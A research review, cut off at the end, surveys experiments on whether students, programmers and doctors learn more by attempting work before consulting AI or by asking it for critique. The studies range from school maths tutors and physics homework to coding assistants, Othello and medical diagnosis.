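In the fraction and reading experiments, at the Turkish school and in the Middlebury labs, people with AI could consult it before trying the work themselves. The results show that asking for answers can do harm, but not that trying first would have prevented it.

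The control groups in the maths experiments attempted every problem alone. Someone who makes the same attempt and then asks an AI for criticism does everything the control group did and also gets help, so it may seem that they should learn at least as much.

This reasoning assumes that people try equally hard when they know help is coming. A student who can see the chat window may write a careless guess to unlock it, then read the solution. The control group couldn't do this and had to struggle with each problem or leave it. If students do this, the attempt-first workflow would lose some of the benefit of working alone, depending on the quality of the attempt.

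An experiment by Kim and colleagues comes closer to testing this. According to Contractor and Reyes, it took place on a maths practice platform where the AI tutored students only after they had attempted each problem. The paper's title reports that AI can improve performance and engagement "without harming learning". That is encouraging, but the lack of harm could be due to the required attempt or to the AI tutoring students instead of giving them answers. The restricted tutor in Turkey also avoided harm, without requiring an attempt.

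To separate the two, researchers could repeat the Turkish experiment with the same restricted tutor in two sets of classes, and require students in only one set to write an attempt before the tutor responds. They could do the same with the plain chat, where requiring an attempt could prevent more harm. Kumar and colleagues, and Akgun and Toker, varied the order similarly and found that trying first helped, but they tested people within the same session. A school trial could also test students weeks later and check whether they were still making real attempts by the fourth session.

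## Classroom trials of AI feedback on students' own work

Five research teams have tested AI help in ordinary courses, in trials lasting from a single lesson to a whole semester. Three compared AI feedback with ordinary feedback, such as a worked solution, after students had got something wrong. None of them found a clear overall advantage for the AI. The other two teams gave some students access to AI tools and let them decide how to use them. In one trial, students' homework scores rose but they did no better on the next exam. In the other, grades fell even though few students had used the tool.

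None of the teams compared trying first with asking AI first. In the comparisons of AI and ordinary feedback, nearly all the students had already made an attempt, so the results are about whether AI critique of their work teaches them more than the feedback they would have received anyway.

### A walkthrough or a worked solution

The largest trial in schools took place in Hamilton County, Tennessee (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026, *Making AI Tutoring Productive*). Nearly 7,000 pupils in Grades 6 to 8 spent one maths lesson on NUMI, practice software that the research team had developed. About a week later, 6,327 of them took a four-question test. Two questions covered the topic they had practised, and two covered a topic that only other pupils had practised.

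Every pupil watched a short video and then solved problems. FutureEd's *Students Slow Down, Learn More With an AI Tutor* gives 8¼ ÷ 3¾ as an example. Pupils using the ordinary software saw a worked solution when they got a problem wrong. For this problem, the solution would convert the numbers to 33/4 and 15/4 and then divide them to get 11/5.

The other pupils had an AI tutor beside the problem. After a pupil's first mistake, it named the likely misunderstanding and led the pupil through the solution one step at a time, asking a short question at each. After later mistakes, it alternated between these walkthroughs and the written solution, where pupils could click on a step to have it explained. The AI's feedback was something between a critique and the correction that the ordinary software gave.

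Oreopoulos and colleagues also required half of the pupils to answer three questions in a row correctly before leaving an exercise, while the rest could leave much sooner. The researchers expected the AI to help more under this rule, because pupils who must solve the next problem themselves have a reason to understand their last mistake.

The published estimates imply these averages for the four combinations:

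| Software and rule | Questions completed, first exercise | Got three in a row, first exercise | Minutes on first exercise | Test score, practised topic | Test score, unpractised topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no rule | 5.2 | 30% | 9 | 39% | 34% |
| AI, no rule | 4.2 | 28% | 11 | 37% | 32% |
| Ordinary, three in a row | 9.8 | 58% | 16 | 37% | 32% |
| AI, three in a row | 6.9 | 57% | 17 | 39% | 33% |

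Among pupils with the ordinary software, the rule nearly doubled both the number of questions completed and the share of pupils who got three in a row right. A week later, these pupils did no better on the test than pupils without the rule. Some may have got three in a row through luck or familiarity with the questions. Others may have understood the method during the lesson and then forgotten it.

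The AI slowed pupils down, but they recovered from mistakes in fewer attempts. Under the rule, pupils with the AI completed about three fewer questions in the first exercise than those without it, in slightly more time. After a mistake, about 40% of those with the AI got their next attempt right, compared with 32% of pupils who saw only the worked solution. They typically needed 2.2 further attempts to reach a correct answer instead of 3.2, but took about eight minutes instead of five.

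These recovery figures are weaker evidence than the test scores. The AI also changed which pupils made mistakes, so the pupils who had a mistake to recover from may have differed between the groups.

Pupils could also get help from the AI before attempting a question, by pressing a button labelled "Help me get started", which offered a choice of two possible first steps. On the first question, before anyone could have had a walkthrough, 55% of pupils with the AI made a mistake, compared with 64% of those without it. Oreopoulos and colleagues estimate that the button explains much of the earliest advantage in recovering from mistakes, but not all of the later advantage.

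The most encouraging test result came from pupils working under the rule. On the question that matched the first exercise, 40% of those with the AI answered correctly, compared with 37% of those without it. The difference, about 0.07 SD, could be due to chance (p = 0.065). Oreopoulos and colleagues focus on this question because nearly everyone had reached the first exercise, while many pupils ran out of time before the second. They point out that the gain is almost as large as that from practising at all, which was about 4 percentage points for that exercise among pupils with the ordinary software and no rule.

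Pupils with both the AI and the rule scored about 3 points higher than pupils who had conventional software with the same rule. FutureEd describes the combination as the winner over conventional software, but pupils who had that software without the rule scored the same as pupils with both, 39% over the two practised questions, after spending about half as long on the first exercise. The AI may have made the rule more useful, but the trial gives little reason to prefer the combination to ordinary practice software.

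It is also unclear which pupils or topics benefited. The paper reports a larger gain, of 6 points, on the topics it classifies as harder and no gain on the easier ones. However, pupils without the AI got 44% right on the "harder" topics and 30% on the "easier" ones, so these labels may not reflect how difficult the topics were for these pupils.

One lesson is a short test of any tutor. The website also ran slowly for part of the week, which probably hurt the pupils with the AI most. Oreopoulos said in the article, which FutureEd reprinted from The Hechinger Report, that there were "at least some hints" of a benefit over having no AI.

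### Feedback on a wrong word

An AI can respond to a student's particular mistake, unlike a textbook, which has to give everyone the same hint. In *LLM Feedback Isn't Automatically Better*, Johnson, Dittel and colleagues tested whether this matters in electronic textbooks that their employer, VitalSource, sells to college students. The books contain practice sentences with a missing word. For a month in the spring of 2026, whenever a student typed a wrong word, the software randomly gave either its usual fixed feedback or feedback from GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model.

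For example, a psychology book might ask which part of the brain forms new memories, and a student might type "amygdala" instead of "hippocampus". The AI would explain that the amygdala mainly deals with emotion and encourage the student to try again. The fixed feedback would show another sentence from the same chapter with the same word missing. If the chapter had no suitable sentence, the student would see more of the surrounding passage or just a message that the answer was wrong.

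The students could then try again or press a button to reveal the answer. Johnson and colleagues analysed 33,834 cases where a student's first answer was wrong.

| What the student did next | AI feedback | Fixed feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Revealed the answer | 61.0% | 64.3% |
| Tried again and got it right | 16.5% | 16.9% |

Students assigned to AI feedback were slightly less likely than those given fixed feedback to reveal the answer straight away, but no more likely to get the word right. Most of the extra attempts were wrong. The likely range for the AI's effect runs from 1.3 percentage points worse than fixed feedback to 0.4 points better, so even a small advantage is unlikely.

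About four in ten of the students assigned to AI feedback saw the fixed feedback instead, because the software discarded any AI reply that contained the missing word. After adjusting for this, the estimated effect on correct answers is a drop of 0.7 points, which could still easily be due to chance.

Johnson and colleagues found that students did best when they saw a second sentence with the same word missing. The software could offer this only for some questions, which may have been easier. But the researchers' explanation is plausible: a student who has forgotten the word "hippocampus" needs a clue that helps them retrieve it, and learning why "amygdala" is wrong may not provide one. Explaining the error might help more with a fraction problem, where it can expose a mistaken rule that the student would otherwise use again.

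The experiment measured only what students did next, with no later test, so either kind of feedback might have taught them more. A larger model than GPT-4.1 nano might also have written better explanations.

More than 60% of students asked for the answer immediately after their first mistake, whichever feedback they saw. This may be the most important result for people who use AI as a critic. The students had tried first, as the usual advice recommends, but most then got the correction with one click instead of fixing the mistake themselves.

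AI feedback may work better when it passes through a human tutor. Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* describes two randomised trials in which AI improved pupils' results in live maths tutoring by text chat. In one, by researchers from Google and Eedi Labs, human tutors reviewed the AI's replies. Oreopoulos and colleagues describe a trial by Wang and colleagues in which an AI made suggestions to the tutors. These tutors asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers, and their pupils were more likely to master the topics. Pupils whose tutors had started with low ratings gained the most.

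### Five weeks of physics homework

In *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters*, Dai, Jiang and colleagues (2025) at Tsinghua University followed students for much longer and measured learning with their ordinary school exams. They ran two five-week trials with Grade 10 physics students at a school in southwest China. The school did not allow smart devices in classrooms, so students handed in work on paper and received printed feedback.

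In the first trial, all students reported which homework problems they had got wrong. Two groups received those problems again two days and seven days later. One group also had a booklet of AI hints and a separate booklet of answers with short explanations from the workbook. The other had only the workbook answers. A control group received nothing back.

The students with AI hints were told to try each problem alone, then read the hint and try again, and look at the answer only if they were still stuck. The hints addressed the student's own mistake and avoided giving formulas or numbers. For example, a hint might direct the student to identify the forces on a block, without giving the equation. This procedure is close to a generate-then-critique workflow. The students with only the workbook answers were also told to try first, so comparing the two groups shows what the hints added.

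The second trial, in the following semester, let students decide when to ask for help by marking problems they found difficult. They received AI feedback the next day. One group also chose the kind of help, such as a hint, an explanation of a concept or more practice problems, while the system chose it for another group. A control group received no AI help.

The table shows how much each group gained or lost on the final exam, in standard deviations, compared with the control group. Dai and colleagues divided the students into thirds by their scores on an earlier exam.

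| Help | All students | Top third | Middle third | Bottom third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old problems with AI hints and workbook answers | +0.21 | +0.11 | +0.10 | **+0.67** |
| Old problems with workbook answers | +0.05 | −0.04 | **−0.54** | +0.74 |
| AI help on request, student chooses the kind | +0.03 | **+0.38** | −0.03 | −0.20 |
| AI help on request, system chooses the kind | +0.11 | +0.31 | +0.11 | −0.02 |

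Only the results in bold were statistically significant. No form of help made a clear difference to students as a whole.

Dai and colleagues emphasise that the weakest students improved when they had AI hints. But those with only workbook answers seemed to improve just as much, although their improvement narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051). Both groups had to return to their mistakes twice, so they may have gained mainly from trying the problems again. One weak student told the researchers that reviewing mistakes was normally too difficult to organise.

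The best evidence for AI hints comes from the middle third, where students with the hints did significantly better than students with only the answers. That comparison involved just 14 students with hints and 10 without. With so many small groups to compare, at least one misleading result would not be surprising. Dai and colleagues also left out about a quarter of the students they recruited because their test scores or questionnaires were incomplete.

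In the second trial, the strongest students gained when they could choose their own help. Interviews suggest this was because stronger students worked through the hints and extra problems, and some made notebooks out of their feedback sheets. Of six students interviewed from the middle and bottom thirds, five said they had looked over the feedback without trying the problems.

Dai and colleagues conclude that weaker students need compulsory support and stronger students should ask for help when they want it. This is plausible, but the two trials cannot establish it because they took place in different semesters and only students in the first repeated their old problems on a schedule. A better test would give all students the same kind of AI feedback and randomly choose which of them had to use it.

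The researchers also asked students how far they planned, monitored and took charge of their own studying, as a measure of autonomy. Among the top third of students in the first trial, autonomy fell by 0.48 SD with AI hints and by 0.97 SD with workbook answers, relative to the control group. Since it also fell with workbook answers, the AI cannot be the whole explanation. Perhaps strong students already had their own way of reviewing mistakes, and a system that chose the problems for them interfered with it.

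In the second trial, autonomy fell by 0.27 SD among students who chose their own kind of help, and the fall was larger among the weakest students. It did not clearly change among students whose help the system chose. This is the opposite of what one might expect if less choice made students less independent. The autonomy measure came from students' own descriptions of how they studied, so it does not show whether anyone became less able to study alone.

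### Better homework and similar exam scores

In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?*, Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026) studied a Carnegie Mellon University course on writing mathematical proofs. They offered students two AI tools. One was a chatbot that students could ask about anything in the course, whether or not they had made their own attempt first. The other gave feedback only after a student submitted a written proof, commenting on particular passages and pointing out gaps in the reasoning.

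The researchers had told the chatbot to give hints instead of complete steps, but students could get more than hints by persisting. In one conversation about divisibility, a student ignored the chatbot's guiding questions and typed "I don't know, tell me", and it gave the next step. The student then typed "Tell me the answer" and got the factorisation as well.

Of the 153 students in the study, 75 received both tools after the first midterm and the other 78 received them after the second. Between the two midterms, the students with early access scored 2.56 points higher on their homework. On the second midterm, which everyone took without AI, the two groups' scores did not differ significantly.

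Homework scores could rise without any learning, because students could run a draft through the feedback tool, fix the flaws it found and hand in a better proof. The exam had similar kinds of problems but not the same ones. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Bassner and colleagues with a similar pattern. Programming students who had either ChatGPT or a tutor that gave hints did better on an exercise, but neither group learned significantly more than students without AI.

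The proof course randomly assigned access to both tools together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The feedback tool might have helped students while the chatbot held them back, or neither might have made much difference. Students still waiting for access could use other AI tools for homework, which would make the effect of early access look smaller.

After the second midterm, all students could choose between the tools. For every 100 additional messages a student sent to the chatbot, their score on the third midterm was about 3 points lower, after the researchers adjusted for earlier scores and students' confidence in their own ability. Using the feedback tool was not associated with lower scores.

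This pattern fits the idea that students learn more when they must write something before they get help, but it is only a correlation. A student who fell behind after the second midterm might have asked the chatbot for more help and also done worse on the third, and the earlier scores would not capture that. Students who were less confident at the start did use the chatbot more. Students who finish a proof early enough to ask for feedback may also be better organised.

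Chen and colleagues recommend against using an open-ended chatbot as a tutor and suggest tools that comment on a student's first attempt. To find out whether such a tool teaches more, they would need to give it to some students and give others the chatbot.

### A university study assistant

In autumn 2025, the University of Maryland tested its own AI study assistant before deciding whether to offer it to all students. The assistant used GPT-4o and materials that instructors chose for each course. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, describes the trial, which included 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors. Lead author Jing Liu is a Maryland education researcher who was not involved in the fraction experiments. The team published its results in October 2026 as *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student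 Performance and Engagement*.

*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that researchers randomly chose 15 of the 30 instructors to add the assistant to their classes. Where they could compare sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower with the assistant. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 SD lower, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. Students with access also took part much less in online discussions, assignments and quizzes, by 0.90 SD in sections of the same course.

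In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement* (Bartanen, 2026), education professor Brendan Bartanen's main criticism is that the reported losses are very large for a tool so few students used. Only about 15% of students with access ever opened the assistant, and about 40% of those had just one session. Most of the use was in one or two science and technology courses. Bartanen argues that so little use should have almost no effect on average, which makes the reported losses hard to believe.

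If only 15% of the class used the assistant and it lowered only their grades, those grades would have to fall by about 2.5 SD to lower the class average by 0.37 SD. A drop that large would move a typical student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1%.

The assistant could have affected students who never opened it, for example by making them feel freer to use other chatbots. Instructors might also have changed how they taught. The trial does not show that either happened. *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) reports the researchers' point that students had other AI tools available anyway.

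Chance differences between instructors are another possible explanation. Although the trial included more than 2,000 students, the researchers randomised only 30 instructors, and the comparison within courses used only some of them. A strict grader lowers the marks of a whole class, and an instructor who sets fewer online quizzes will record less participation, with or without AI. Instructors also assigned the course grades, which makes the grades a less uniform measure than a common exam.

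Jennifer King Rice, the university's provost and one of the paper's authors, told Palmer, "We don't have clear findings from the study." The university has not yet made the assistant more widely available.

Even if the estimate is right, it describes the effect of giving a class access to an assistant, not the effect of asking for critique after an attempt. By default, the assistant answered questions directly. Instructors could switch it to a mode that guided students towards an answer, but Bartanen points out that only two had that mode on at the end of the term.

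The students who used it seldom asked for criticism either. When Jing Liu and colleagues classified their requests, only 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work. About 74% were for information, explanations or solutions, and another 11% were for practice or test preparation. The trial therefore cannot show what would have happened if students had drafted an answer, asked what was wrong with it and revised it.

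Barshay reports that Jing Liu also studied Goblins, a maths website more closely connected to pupils' own work. About 6,000 middle-school pupils in Arizona could use it during the 2025–26 school year. Teachers chose the problems, and an AI tutor helped pupils through them step by step, using text, speech and a virtual whiteboard. Pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on the state's year-end maths test than similar pupils who used the site less or not at all. This may be because more motivated pupils did more problems, and Accelerate, the organisation that commissioned the study, hopes to fund a randomised trial to find out.

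## Questioning the AI's answers

Someone who lets the AI answer first can still ask why the answer is right, look for mistakes in it or try to explain it. In one randomised experiment, beginners who had to explain an AI's code before using it were about half as likely to fail a later task done without AI. Two experiments with similar requirements found no clear gain in learning. Most of the other evidence comes from comparing people who chose to ask good questions with people who did not, and asking a good question usually takes some knowledge of the subject.

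### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. None of them had used Trio before. The first task was to write a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran. A random half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write the whole solution if asked. The other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

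The programmers who had used AI scored 0.74 SD lower on the quiz (p = 0.01). The paper reports this gap as 17%, but also as 4.15 marks out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points. The AI users did not finish significantly faster, partly because some spent a long time writing to the assistant, in one case 11 minutes. But all 26 of them completed both tasks, while four of the 26 programmers without AI ran out of time.

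The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors, typically three compared with one for those with AI, and had to resolve them alone. Some of these errors revealed a central idea of the Trio library. A programmer has to write "await" before calling a function that may pause, and anyone who forgets sees a warning that the function never ran. Programmers who received working code from the assistant rarely saw that warning.

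The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it does not show how long the gap lasted. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) suggests that some of it could persist. The experiment tested 55 students on programs they had just written, with or without AI. Two days later, 65% of those who had worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their code, compared with 45% of those who had used it.

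### Six ways of using the same assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers' screens and sorted 24 of the 26 AI users into six patterns.

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
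| Asked only about concepts, and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with a question or two, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it debug or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

These results don't fit "try first" or "question the AI" very well. The two people with the best scores let the AI write the code before they tried to understand it. The four with the worst scores kept showing the AI their code and asking it to find or fix the problem, which looks much more like trying first.

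Those four also asked between 5 and 15 questions each, but they wanted the AI to solve the problem or confirm that the code worked. One such message read, "Does that look right? If so let's move on". If the pattern is real, what people ask about matters more than how often they ask, and asking the AI to check one's work can be another way of leaving the work to the AI.

The groups are much too small to establish that. The published figures imply that quiz scores had an SD of about 21 percentage points. With that much variation, the average of two people would differ from the average of a larger, similar group by at least 15 points about a third of the time. Shen and Tamkin also devised the six patterns after watching the recordings, then split them by score into three good and three bad, which guarantees a gap between the two halves. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of AI and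 practice habits, points out that Shen and Tamkin report no formal test of where the harm was concentrated.

The programmers also chose how to use the AI. Someone whose code keeps failing has more reason to ask for help with debugging, so repeated requests could be a sign that they were already struggling. A programmer who understands the code quickly may have time left to ask questions about it.

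Even at face value, the scores do not show that asking good questions made up for using AI. The 12 people in the top three rows averaged 69%, close to the average of roughly two-thirds for the programmers without AI. If those 12 were the more capable or more interested half of the AI group, they might have scored even higher without AI.

Slowing down by typing out the AI's code by hand did not seem to help. The nine people who did this scored no better on the quiz than the nine who pasted the code.

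### Having to explain the code

To test whether questioning an answer improves learning, researchers have to require some people to do it. Sankaranarayanan (2026) did this in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* with 78 students and recent graduates of coding courses. They knew some JavaScript but had no professional experience with React, a popular tool for building web pages. One group built a program without AI, another could freely use code from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a third had the same AI but had to explain each piece of its code before adding it.

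A second AI scored the explanations from 1 to 5 and blocked the code until an explanation scored at least 3. Saying that a button adds a course to the list would earn 1, and naming the function that sends the course to the database and then changes the screen would earn 2. To pass, the learner had to explain how the parts worked together to produce the result.

Both AI groups built programs that worked better than the programs from the group without AI. They then had 30 minutes to do maintenance work on a program without using AI. Of the people who had used AI freely, 77% failed, compared with 39% of those who had been forced to explain the AI's code.

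This is the best evidence that people can protect their understanding after an AI has answered first. But the requirement was much stricter than a habit of asking questions. Nobody could skip it, and anyone whose explanation fell short received two or three guiding questions and had to try again. The second AI was therefore giving learners some tutoring, which could explain part of the benefit.

Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues (2024) had less success with similar requirements in *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code*. Their first experiment had 82 students from a university data structures course. A comparison group saw the AI's code with a detailed explanation and could use it immediately. Seven other groups of about ten students each had to do something extra with the code. One group had to work out what each step should do before the software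 revealed the line for it. Another could see the code but had to predict the values of variables as it ran, and a third answered questions about what parts of the code did.

Everyone then wrote two similar programs without AI. The comparison group averaged 32%, compared with 58% for the students who had worked out each step and 54% for those who had predicted values. Despite these large differences, none of the seven groups did significantly better than the comparison group, because the groups were small and scores varied widely within them.

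In a second experiment, 42 students each used the plain explanation and improved versions of the two most promising methods, with a different topic for each of the three. They then filled in missing lines of code without AI.

| Method | Time with the AI's code | Score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Read the code and its explanation | 8 min | 58% |
| Work out each step before seeing its line | 14 min | 55% |
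| Predict values and explain parts of the code | 21 min | 64% |

The differences in scores could again be due to chance. The method that scored highest in the first experiment scored lowest in the second, which suggests its earlier lead was at least partly luck. But the extra time was real in both experiments, and a student who spent those six or 13 minutes on another problem might have learned as much.

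Kazemitabaar and colleagues nevertheless recommend having students work out each step, because it seemed to improve their judgement of their own ability. Students' confidence that they could write similar code correlated with their later scores at 0.26 for this method and about 0.15 for the other two. All three correlations are weak, and the paper includes no test of whether they differ.

The two projects may have reached different results because Sankaranarayanan measured whether people could maintain a program, while Kazemitabaar and colleagues mostly measured whether people could write new code using the same ideas. Explaining a program could easily help someone repair it without making them much better at writing a new one.

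The comparison groups differed as well. In the experiments by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, the students who simply read the AI's code also saw an explanation, and in the first experiment the researchers advised them to move on only once they felt they understood it. They had less reason to skim than someone using AI to finish a program.

It may also matter who does the explaining. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), which examines what programmers write about losing track of their own code, warns that a plausible explanation from an AI does not necessarily give a person lasting understanding. It recommends that colleagues ask whoever submitted a change to explain the reasoning behind it before they accept it. A learner can do something similar by closing the chat and explaining the answer to someone else, although a friend may accept a weaker explanation than Sankaranarayanan's marking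 system would.

### Talking through a board game

*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, October 2026) reports on what people say to an AI when nobody tells them how to use it. In the second of its two studies, 111 people played the end of a game of Othello with help from an assistant based on GPT-5.5, then played two similar endings alone. Othello players place discs on a board and capture lines of the opponent's discs by trapping them at both ends. The assistant had access to the best move at every turn and would give it to anyone who asked.

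Players who more often explained their thinking to the assistant captured more discs when they later played alone (a correlation of 0.36). Players who more often asked for the best move captured fewer (−0.22), although they had done better with the assistant. In the first study, in which 139 people played Connect Four, those who did well alone had also explained their thinking more often.

One of the best Othello players suggested a move and said it would stop White from taking a corner. The assistant replied that White could still take the corner by capturing along a diagonal. The player had not realised diagonals counted. The assistant could correct this misunderstanding because the player had revealed it, which is how the generate-then-critique workflow should work.

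Another player questioned the AI much more sceptically, asking whether it had considered other outcomes and was certain of its choice. This player won with the AI's help, finishing with 41 of the 64 discs, but averaged only 26 when playing alone, which was below the median. Asking an AI whether it is sure may help someone decide whether to follow its advice, but it doesn't require them to understand the position.

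Sharing an idea with an AI can have the same result as asking it for the answer. When players named a move and asked whether it was good, the assistant was very likely to reply with the best move. It was much less likely to do so when they asked why something had happened or what would follow from a move. Li and colleagues confirmed that the wording affected the reply by rewriting some of the players' messages and sending them to the assistant again. For instance, asking about the previous move led it to describe the board more often. Li and colleagues did not show that these replies made anyone a better player.

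The main results are correlations, so people who think carefully about a game may be more likely both to talk about it and to play well. Li and colleagues tried to control for this with each player's first move, which everyone made before the assistant became available, their confidence in that move, and their opinion of their own skill. The link between thinking aloud and playing well remained. But these measures hardly predicted how well people played even in a group of 100 who never had AI, so controlling for them could not have removed much of the difference in ability.

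On average, people who had used the assistant played no better or worse alone than people who had not used AI. But those who had explained their thinking in at least 40% of their messages captured 1.8 more discs per game than the people without AI.

Players' opinions of the assistant did not reliably reflect what they had gained. One player asked it about general principles, such as whether edge squares were usually better than middle ones, and lost badly with 19 discs. This player complained that the assistant was unhelpful, but then tied for the best score in the unaided games.

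### Corrected beliefs without better judgement

The players could ask for an answer before thinking about the position for long. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026), people committed to a judgement first. In three sessions over four weeks, 67 people judged whether news headlines with photographs were real or fake. They then discussed each headline with an AI that searched the web and argued for the correct answer. They could challenge the AI for up to nine exchanges before giving a final judgement, and afterwards they judged new items alone.

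The discussions improved people's judgements of the items they discussed by an average of 21 percentage points. But people did not get better at judging news on their own. At the start of the last session, before they used the AI that day, their accuracy was 6.8 points lower than at the start of the first. The likely range runs from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 2, so the drop could be due to chance, but any improvement was probably small.

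People's accuracy on new items they judged right after using the AI fell by 15.3 points between the first session and the last. Nearly all of the decline was on fake items. Rani and colleagues suggest that people had come to rely on the AI to spot fakes.

The study had no group that judged the same news without AI, so it cannot show that the AI caused the decline. People may have become bored with the task or tired by the end of a session. They did better at the start of the next session, which fits either tiredness or a temporary reliance on the AI. They also had little practice, with only four discussions in each session, which makes their lack of improvement less surprising.

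People kept questioning the AI. Rani and colleagues searched the conversations for phrases such as "how do you know" and "are you sure", and found them in 12.8% of people's messages in the first session and 15.6% in the last. This crude count doesn't measure how good the questions were, and it gives no evidence that asking more of them improved anyone's judgement.

Guiding questions from the AI may have worked better. People whose AI asked more of them were somewhat better at spotting fakes alone afterwards (a correlation of 0.29). However, the researchers looked at many features of the conversations, and a few correlations of this size would probably appear by chance.

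This attempt-first exercise did not build skill, perhaps because the AI was designed to persuade. It gave people both the evidence and the conclusion, so they could accept that a photograph was fake without learning how to check the next. By the fourth week, 18 of the 67 had gone from doubting the AI to feeling it had taught them something.

### Criticising what one does not yet understand

A person has to know something about a subject to notice that an answer is wrong. A learner who subtracts the tops and bottoms of fractions separately wouldn't notice the mistake in an AI solution that did the same. Teachers sometimes try to help students learn to spot errors by giving them work that contains deliberate mistakes, and AI makes such work easy to produce.

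In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Riegel and colleagues (2026) tried this with 917 students on an introductory programming course at the University of Auckland. Students described a task to an AI, which wrote the code. Whenever the code was correct, the software secretly replaced it with a version that had a small fault. For example, a program meant to count the negative numbers in a list might count each one twice. The researchers had warned students that the AI was likely to make mistakes.

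Of the students who edited the code the first time they met a deliberate fault, 92% got it working without asking the AI again, typically by changing only about four characters. When the AI had made the mistake itself, often because the student had described the task badly, 63% succeeded, and they had to change much more of the code.

This shows that beginners can correct an AI under favourable conditions. The software ran each program and showed students a case where it failed, so they did not have to notice the error themselves. The code was also nearly right, and the tasks covered topics from their course. On the hardest task, adding binary numbers, the AI's first attempt almost always failed even without a deliberate fault, and only about half of the students who tried the task completed it.

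Outside such an exercise, students may have no failed test to alert them to an AI's mistake. A student reading a fluent summary of a legal case, for example, has to suspect an error before looking for one. The Auckland students were not tested later without AI, and no group worked with correct code, so the study does not show whether repairing faults taught them to find others. Many said the exercise was useful practice in reading and debugging code.

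Kazemitabaar and colleagues had included deliberate errors among their seven methods, with less encouraging results. They put three or four errors into programs that were slightly too hard for the students to write alone. The software would point out the faulty lines and eventually show the correction. The students rated their frustration at 73 out of 100, compared with 47 for those who saw correct code, and six of the 11 described the errors as confusing. Some relied on the hints until they had nothing left to work out themselves.

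Faulty code may therefore be good practice for people who could almost have written the program themselves, but a poor introduction for less skilled programmers. That would match the expertise reversal effect in research on worked examples. Neither study of faulty code tested this directly.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) measured what people knew before they reviewed an AI's work. The researchers asked 54 computer science students to build a variation of noughts and crosses. Half used a coding agent, an AI that edits a program directly. They could inspect each change and accept or reject it, and the agent summarised what it had done. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, general examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

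The students who used the agent built better games in less time, but their understanding of their code was more than 0.8 SD lower. Being able to review every change did not make up for having the agent write the code. Students who simply accepted the changes tended to understand the least.

All the students had taken a quiz on web programming beforehand. With the agent, those who had done badly on it built games that worked about as well as everyone else's. But students who started with more knowledge understood more of their finished code, whichever AI they had used. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), a study of 15 graduate students using the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, those who kept inspecting and revising the code understood it better. They may have learned from checking the code, or checked it more because they knew what to look for.

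## Doctors and other professionals

Researchers have compared trying first with asking AI first among doctors and vets, but measured only the decisions they made with the AI's help. Other studies have tested how well professionals work alone after using AI, but did not compare the two orders. The best known of these found that experienced doctors detected fewer precancerous growths without AI once they had started using it on other patients. A later trial found no decline after doctors stopped using the AI.

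### Diagnosing before or after the AI

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Nearly all worked in internal medicine, and just over half were still in specialist training. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and suggested up to three next steps, such as further tests.

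The researchers set up a version of GPT-4 to analyse each case, compare its analysis with the doctor's and comment on every diagnosis. One group of 27 doctors could use it from the start. The other 43 first answered using conventional resources, such as medical databases and Google, then pasted their answers into the chat. After reading the AI's analysis and critique, they could revise their answers. This second group tried first and then received critique, but the AI also gave them its own diagnoses.

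Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on average, and those who answered first scored 82% after revising. That gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22). Both groups did better than the 75% that the doctors who answered first had scored on their initial answers, using only conventional resources. No separate group worked without AI throughout, so some of the improvement from those initial answers may come from looking at each case twice.

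The doctors who saw the AI first were 8.9 percentage points ahead on the final diagnosis and next steps, which would matter most to a patient (likely range 1 to 16 points, p = 0.026). This was one of several secondary comparisons, and Everett and colleagues describe the whole trial as exploratory. Doctors who tried the case before seeing the AI took about a minute longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance.

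Nobody tested the doctors again without AI, so the trial cannot show whether either order improves or protects people's skill at diagnosis. The students in the Turkish school also did much better while they had AI, but they lost that lead in the exam.

The way the AI presented its opinion may have mattered more than when the doctors saw it. In an earlier trial with the same cases, Goh, Gallo and colleagues found that ordinary GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' scores. Everett and colleagues credit the difference to their instructions, which made the AI compare and criticise. But their doctors also had more practice with chatbots, since only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

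### When the AI repeats the doctor's answer

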